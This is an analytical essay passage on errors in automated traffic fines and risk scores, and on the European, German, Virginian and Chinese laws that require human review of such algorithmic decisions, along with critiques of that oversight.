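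According to the government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, the police examine the evidence before they decide whether to prosecute. But the fault came to light through a driver. The minister's statement to Parliament, by Lightwood, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, gives the sequence:

1. On 10 September 2025, after a driver had challenged a speeding offence on the M5, National Highways told the transport department about a fault there.
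2. On 13 October it told ministers that the problem was national.
3. On 17 October it instructed its supplier to stop sending data from the variable speed cameras to the police.
4. In mid-December the government told the public.

Wrong cases could therefore still reach the police for five weeks after the first report. Lightwood said the later silence was meant to protect road safety, since drivers might have sped up if they knew enforcement had stopped. This is a serious reason, but drivers who had already been punished waited two more months to learn that the evidence might be wrong.

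National Highways counted about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, or about 0.04 per cent of the roughly 6 million activations on the affected cameras. Not every activation leads to a penalty, so these figures do not show how many penalties were wrong or what share of all penalties they made up.

The government promised to refund wrongly fined drivers, remove their penalty points and correct any wrong prosecutions. Police forces are to contact these drivers, so they do not have to apply. This is more generous than the Australian Capital Territory's decision to treat paid fines as settled. Transport Focus (2025), an independent watchdog, called for the police to contact people quickly and for any redress to be simple and fair. Lightwood also promised an independent investigation and told National Highways to search for errors going back to 2019.

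Police chiefs told the forces involved to drop cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. This cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and ended thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. Many of those drivers had presumably been speeding, so the response to a fault in about 2,650 activations also let off a much larger number of offenders.

### Matching the check to the error

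Better reviewers can remove only the errors visible in the photograph. Suppose a camera system wrongly flags 100 drivers, and the error is visible in 60 of the photographs. Reviewers who catch half of the visible errors will let 70 wrong fines through. If they catch 90 per cent, 46 wrong fines will remain, including the 40 that no reviewer could detect from the photograph. Repeated checks like Queensland's cannot remove those 40 either.

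To catch visible errors, reviewers need enough time and a clear instruction to reject doubtful pictures. It also helps to give them information they can check the software's result against. The Dutch reviewers who see a car's registered make and colour can notice when the camera has misread a dented number plate and identified the wrong owner. A map of the legal parking zones could have helped New York's reviewers, provided it did not come from the same faulty settings.

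Systems should check automatically for errors in dates, registers and signs. Some Dutch operators look up each car with no recorded payment again at night, in case the payment register was down when the camera passed. England's system could discard any camera activation close to a change in the speed limit, or compare the camera's log with the sign's log before sending a case to the police.

Another check, a "circuit breaker", stops further fines when one car has collected too many, even if nobody knows the cause. Five of the nine Dutch municipalities had one, three did not, and the ninth gave an unclear answer. One large city stops fining a car after three fines in two weeks and investigates. A rule like that would have limited the damage for the resident with the new number plate, and probably for Han. Another city's limit of five a day is much weaker, since a driver could receive 15 fines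 in less than three days.

When a missing fact can only be checked on the street, somebody may have to go and look, which takes a lot of staff time. A camera car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour. At 11 fines per 1,000 scans, that is about 13 fines an hour. An officer following the car would have less than five minutes for each, including travel, and would also have to visit cars that turned out to be legally parked. Sending an officer only to unclear cases takes less time, but the office reviewer must first realise that a case is unclear, and a photograph of a van may look clear even though the driver is indoors delivering a parcel.

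Digital permits are a cheaper way to avoid wrongly fining disabled drivers. A Dutch app lets them link their card to up to three number plates, so the camera car can find the permit in the register. But the app requires a digital identity, and some people who need the card may struggle to use it.

### Access to measurement data

The M5 case shows that a driver can expose an error that reviewers cannot see. Drivers can do this reliably only if they know which records exist. When the Dutch authority surveyed the nine municipalities in January 2025, none mentioned the camera car in its fine letters, and only one told drivers they could ask for the photographs. Seven required drivers to pay while their objection was pending.

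German constitutional courts have strengthened drivers' rights to the data behind a speeding fine. Courts treat readings from approved speed cameras as a "standardised measurement procedure". If the device has a valid calibration and the operator followed the manual, a court can accept the reading, minus a small tolerance, without examining how the device produced it. A driver who disputes the speed has to point to a specific sign of error, which is difficult without seeing the data.

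In July 2019 the constitutional court of the German state of Saarland overturned a speeding conviction because the camera had stored only the final speed, not the raw measurements an expert would need to check it. The court held that this violated the driver's rights to a fair trial and an effective defence, and did not require him to show first that the reading was wrong. The decision applied only in Saarland, and courts in other states mostly declined to follow it.

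In November 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a fair trial includes, in principle, access to information about a speed measurement that the authorities hold but have not put in the case file. Lower courts had upheld the authorities' refusal to give a driver this information. A driver must request the information early and specify what he wants, and it must be connected with the accusation and potentially relevant to his defence. Courts can still rely on the standardised procedure if he finds no concrete reason for doubt.

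The federal ruling gives drivers access to existing data, whereas the Saarland ruling required the device to store the data. This matters because a manufacturer can make a reading impossible to check by designing a camera that deletes its raw data. In 2023 the federal court declined to take up a complaint that the constitution requires devices to store raw data, finding it inadequately argued.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what raw data can prove. A laser device measures the distance to an approaching car every 0.3 seconds and calculates a speed from the first and last readings.

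| Time | Distance if the laser stays on the car | Distance if the last reading is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 seconds | 50 m | 50 m |
| 0.3 seconds | 45 m | 45 m |
| 0.6 seconds | 40 m | 40 m |
| 0.9 seconds | 35 m | 30 m |
| **Calculated speed** | **60 km/h** | **80 km/h** |

A driver who sees only "80 km/h" cannot tell that anything went wrong. An expert with all four distances would notice that the car seems to double its speed in the last interval, and could give the court that as a reason to doubt the result. Calibration and repair records can raise similar doubts. But the data may also confirm the speed, and an expert's fee can easily exceed the fine.

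The English drivers needed the sign's log, with the exact time the limit changed. Raw speed data would not have helped them, because the cameras had measured their speed correctly. A right limited to measurement data would not cover the log, but the German federal court's test probably would, since the log exists and bears directly on the accusation. A Dutch driver who stopped to unload may find no official record that helps. She would need her own evidence, such as a time-stamped delivery note or a statement from the person who received the boxes.

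## Laws that require a person to decide

The German rulings help drivers see the data behind a speeding fine, but only after they have been accused. Other laws apply earlier and require a person to take part in the decision. The European Union has several such rules, Virginia adopted one for criminal justice in 2025, and China has one for automatic monitoring, including traffic cameras. These laws differ in how much they require the person to do and in what happens if that person does too little.

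### Europe's limits on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least give their point of view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

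Police, prosecutors and criminal courts generally come under a separate European Union law, *Directive (EU) 2016/680*, known as the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an "adverse legal effect" on a person or significantly affect them. A law can authorise exceptions, but it must at least give the person the right to human intervention. The person's consent is not enough to permit such a decision, which is sensible because someone in police custody cannot freely refuse.

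An authority could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve every output without reading it. European data protection regulators have said that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, when it ruled for drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had made the decisions, but the court found that the company had not shown that their role was more than symbolic. The Amsterdam court would probably have given less weight to the login and click that satisfied a Florida court.

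Britain has since added the idea to its own version of the GDPR, which refers to "meaningful human involvement". Under the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, anyone assessing whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automatic evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour.

### When a score counts as a decision

A person can also decide in name while relying almost entirely on a score that someone else produced. The EU Court of Justice considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, after a private German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders made the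 actual decisions.

If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the score to her. The agency had not made a decision, and the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The court closed this gap in three steps:

1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, such as the probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. SCHUFA produced that probability by automated processing.
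3. The probability significantly affected the applicant, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision, and SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions to do it lawfully. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains.

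Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the third step depends on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. A score that lenders often disregard might not count as a decision.

### What the ruling could mean for a bail score

The SCHUFA ruling concerned loans, so applying it to bail is interpretation, not settled law. A bail score would normally fall under the Law Enforcement Directive instead of the GDPR. But both laws refer to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a European court could apply the same reasoning, with the judge in the lender's place. The court would have to decide whether judges draw strongly on the score.

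The American courts described earlier give some idea of the answer. The table shows how often judges followed recommendations that went against the defendant.

| Court | Recommendation | Judges followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | Detain | 46% |
| Dane County, Wisconsin | Require cash bail | 52% |
| Four counties in Utah | Do not release without cash bail | 84% |
| Santa Cruz County, California | Detain | 84% |

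The first two figures are far below "almost all cases", and a court could decide either way on whether 84 per cent qualifies. But Utah's judges refused release to 85 per cent of such defendants when they had not seen the PSA, so the high rate of agreement there does not mean that they relied on it. A court would need to know what judges decide without the score, and hardly any jurisdiction could provide that information.

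The concern about secrecy in the ruling applies more clearly to COMPAS than to the PSA, whose point system is public. A judge who relies on COMPAS cannot explain its score, just as the lender could not explain the SCHUFA score.

Even if the score counted as a decision, the directive would give a defendant less protection than the GDPR gives a borrower. The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The directive's right of access covers the data, their origin and the purpose of using them, but does not mention the logic. A defendant who wanted to know how the score weighted each factor would have to rely on national law or the right to a fair trial. A legislature could also authorise the score if the defendant could obtain human intervention, and a hearing before a judge who was free to disagree with the score might well meet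 that condition.

Under this reasoning, a court could escape the prohibition by showing that its judges often ignore the score, even if they ignore it in the wrong cases. The mid-Atlantic city could use this defence, although most of its judges made worse predictions than the tool.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the software itself. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed by use in Annex III. The entry on justice covers AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular set of facts. Sentencing software like Malaysia's would fit that description.

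The entry on law enforcement lists five uses:

- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- lie detectors and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A bail score that a judge reads alongside the charge and the evidence is therefore more likely to be classed as high-risk than banned.

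The PSA may also fall outside the Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The PSA's designers used data to choose its points, but the finished tool only adds them up. A defendant scored by the PSA could therefore have less protection than one given the same score by a machine-learning system.

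Addleshaw Goddard reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to mean that adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. Human involvement is one of the duties that apply to systems on the list. By contrast, the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a human genuinely makes the decision.

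Article 14 sets out these duties. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output
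- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

An authority that uses the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the competence requirement remains in force after this year's amendments, which loosened a more general duty to train staff.

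The EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. In the experiments described earlier, neither training nor warnings reliably prevented people from following bad advice. Article 14 does not set a minimum time per case or require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt the police from it.

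The statement that judges' final decisions "must remain a human-driven activity" appears only in the Act's preamble. Courts can use it to interpret the articles, but it is not a separate rule that a defendant could accuse a judge of breaking.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. Its preamble blames delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

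| Systems | High-risk duties begin |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including law enforcement and justice | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. Under the 2024 text, systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A court that installs sentencing software before December 2027 could therefore use it for some time before Article 14 applies.

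### Whether fine cameras are high-risk

Annex III does not mention cameras that detect phone use, unworn seat belts or speeding. They would be high-risk only if one of its more general entries covered them, and none fits well.

| Entry in Annex III | Does a camera used for fines fit? |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | No, if it reads number plates and looks for phones. A camera that identified drivers by face could fit. |
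| Safety components in road traffic | Probably not, because a fine that arrives weeks later does not control traffic. |
| Law enforcement | Only if the offence is criminal and the software performs one of the five listed tasks. |
| Administration of justice | No, because the reviewer is not a judicial authority. |

The second entry in the annex refers to the management and operation of road traffic. That describes software that sets the limit on an electronic motorway sign much better than software that reports drivers for ignoring it. A camera company might still imply, without meaning to, that its software falls under this entry. Companies often advertise cameras as saving lives, and under the 2026 amendments, software has a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety.

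The law enforcement entry is harder to rule out. Many countries treat traffic offences as administrative, but EU law does not always follow the national classification. In 2021 the Court of Justice held in a Latvian case that traffic offences leading to penalty points were criminal for the purposes of the GDPR, although Latvia classed them as administrative. If courts read the AI Act the same way, some camera fines would pass the first test.

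The software would still have to perform a task on the high-risk list. A phone detector produces evidence but does not evaluate its reliability. Its work might count as profiling, which EU law defines as the automatic evaluation of personal aspects such as behaviour, location or movements. That definition is hard to apply to a single photograph of a single act, but easier to apply to a system that tracked a driver's journeys or ranked repeat offenders. Most cameras used for fines are therefore probably outside that list.

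Drivers would then depend mainly on the GDPR or the directive. If some drivers in Athens received notices before anyone had looked at the photographs, as one Greek newspaper reported, they might argue that software alone had made a decision about them. The SCHUFA ruling's broad reading of "decision" would help them, although Greek law might authorise the procedure. A disabled driver in the Netherlands would have a weaker case under Article 22 because an office worker decided to fine her, although from a photograph that did not show the card that cleared her.

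### Virginia and China

Virginia's House Bill 1642, in force since 1 July 2025, requires the judicial officer or other person responsible to make decisions on pretrial detention or release, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation. It prohibits making any of these decisions without a human decision-maker. If an AI tool's recommendation or prediction is used in a decision, the defendant can raise any challenge or objection that the law already permits.

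The statute identifies who is responsible at every stage of a criminal case more plainly than the European rules do. But it does not require that person to give reasons for following a recommendation or to have enough time to examine it, and it does not entitle the defendant to see the formula. Virginia's judges already made the final decision under the state's sentencing tool, so the new rule would not have prevented the problems that Stevenson and Doleac found there.

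China's Administrative Penalty Law, in its revised form, has applied since 15 July 2021. Article 41 deals with devices that automatically record offences, including traffic cameras, and sets out conditions for each stage:

1. Before an agency uses such a device, it must carry out a legal and a technical review. The device must meet the relevant standards, and the agency must place it reasonably, mark it clearly and publish its location.
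2. The records must be true, clear, complete and accurate, and the agency must check that they are.
3. A record that the agency has not checked, or that fails the check, cannot be used as evidence for a penalty.
4. The agency must promptly tell the person what he is accused of and make it easy for him to look up the record and respond.

Several of these conditions address errors described in the previous section. A legal review should have stopped Greece's average-speed cases before the cameras went live, and a requirement for clear records would have helped the driver whose photograph was mostly dark. The third condition is the most useful because it makes a fine depend on the check, so an agency that skips the check loses its evidence.

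The article does not specify how closely the agency must check a record or require a person to do it, so an agency might argue that a check by a second program was enough. Whether drivers in China benefit also depends on how willing courts are to exclude unchecked records, which cannot be determined from the text.

### Green's criticism

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that laws requiring a person to decide may do more harm than good. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and 7 called for human input to be "meaningful".

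Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are easy to avoid and do not affect most tools in criminal justice, where a person already has the final word. Discretion does not help if people override the recommendations they should follow. None of the seven documents defined meaningful oversight precisely, but they generally called for an overseer who is free to disagree, understands the algorithm and considers everything else that matters. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and one in which a more transparent model made errors harder to spot. These findings are a problem for Article 14, which relies on overseers' ability to understand a system and interpret its output.

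Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, yet ask the same people to check the predictions. Green argues that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

His second objection is that the promise of oversight leads people to accept bad tools. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics attacked it, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Green finds the same contradiction in *Loomis*, because a score cannot improve a sentence if it is not allowed to change it. He thinks officials who do not trust a tool without frequent overrides should fix it or stop using it.

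The first objection is too sweeping for traffic cameras, where a reviewer can often see whether an object is a phone. Queensland's reviewers rejected most of what the software flagged. They may have missed some errors, but their work was hardly useless. The evidence on judges is also less one-sided than Green suggests. In Dane County, the judge required less unnecessary bail than following the PSA alone would have.

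His second objection is stronger, and it applies even where oversight works. The Queensland Audit Office found that the state had never fully assessed the ethical risks of its cameras, even though three people reviewed each case that led to a fine. Human checks can make such an assessment seem less urgent.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes another risk of putting a person at the end of an automated process. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human protects the technological system by absorbing the blame, despite having had little control over what the system did. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the cockpit automation that had left them poorly prepared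 to take over.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

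Camera reviewers could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a city gives a reviewer five seconds per image and an inaccurate map of the bus lanes, and she approves 50 tickets for legally parked cars. The law names her as the person who decided. The city can therefore retrain or dismiss her and tell the public it has dealt with the problem, while the people who set the pace and supplied the map keep their jobs.

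Judges fit the idea less well. They have far more power over the outcome than a reviewer does, and American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings. Albright's findings in Kentucky suggest that a recommendation can instead shield the judge who follows it from blame. A law that names the judge as decision-maker makes it harder for the judge to blame the recommendation.

### The value of a named decision-maker

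Defenders of these laws can reply that a defendant needs a person's decision to appeal against. Denis Modili could ask the Malaysian High Court to reduce his sentence because a magistrate had imposed it and given a reason for exceeding the software's proposal. If the software had imposed ten months by itself, his lawyer would have had to challenge the model, which was confidential. A judge can also listen to the defendant's explanation.

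This is a good argument for keeping a person in charge, and it would still hold if the software improved. But it does not show that the person will notice errors, and the benefit goes only to those who appeal. Green similarly argues that people can use the right to demand human intervention only after a decision has harmed them, and that many will not know they have this right. An appeal can also end without anyone examining the tool, as Sukerdi's did in Malaysia.

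The AI Act goes a little further by letting people ask for a clear explanation of the role a system played in a decision about them. This right covers decisions based on most of the systems in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A defendant who learned that the software had proposed his exact sentence would have more to argue on appeal. The named person would still answer for the individual decision, and somebody else should have to answer for choosing the tool. Green's alternative is meant to provide that second kind of accountability.

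### Proof before adoption

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would publish a report on whether the decision is suited to an algorithm at all and whether the algorithm is trustworthy, meaning transparent and well tested for the task. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

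The answers to the two questions determine what role the algorithm can have:

| | Little need for human discretion | Great need for human discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | Only people |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

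In this scheme, sentencing with a secret score belongs at the top right, so courts should not use such a score. An accurate speed camera belongs at the bottom left. A public bail score is harder to place. Even if it is trustworthy, a judge has to weigh more than risk, so the court would need evidence that the score improves her decisions. Green suggests testing a tool first on members of the public, then on the professionals who will use it, and monitoring those professionals after the tool is adopted.

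A city could test its camera reviewers at little cost by mixing a few hundred photographs with known answers into their normal work and counting their mistakes before sending any fines. New York's 60-day warning period would have been a good time to do this, since wrong notices carried no fine then.

A rough calculation from the Dane County figures suggests that a bail trial would need about 8,000 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points in the judge's error rate, and about 50,000 to detect a fall of two points. The county had 1,891 first arrests in a year, so the smaller trial would take more than four years and the larger one about 26. Several counties could pool their cases, but the result would be of little use unless their release rules were similar.

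The scheme also treats judges without a tool as the safe option. Nobody asks a court to prove that its judges make good decisions on their own, yet Angelova and colleagues found that most of the judges they studied would have done better by following the tool. A strict proof requirement could block a modest improvement because a trial of the tool was too small to detect it. Officials would also have to agree on what counts as an improvement. In Utah, for example, they would have to decide whether fewer unnecessary bail orders were worth a few more rearrests, because no trial of the tool could settle that.

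Democratic approval would not be enough either. Virginia's legislature asked for its sentencing tool, and Kentucky's passed a law that made judges consider a risk score, but neither first required evidence that judges would use the scores well.

A legislature could instead allow a new tool for a fixed period, require that judges see it only in even-numbered cases, as Dane County did, and let the permission expire unless the results justified renewing it. Officials would then have to defend their choice of tool on a set date, whatever judges had done with it.
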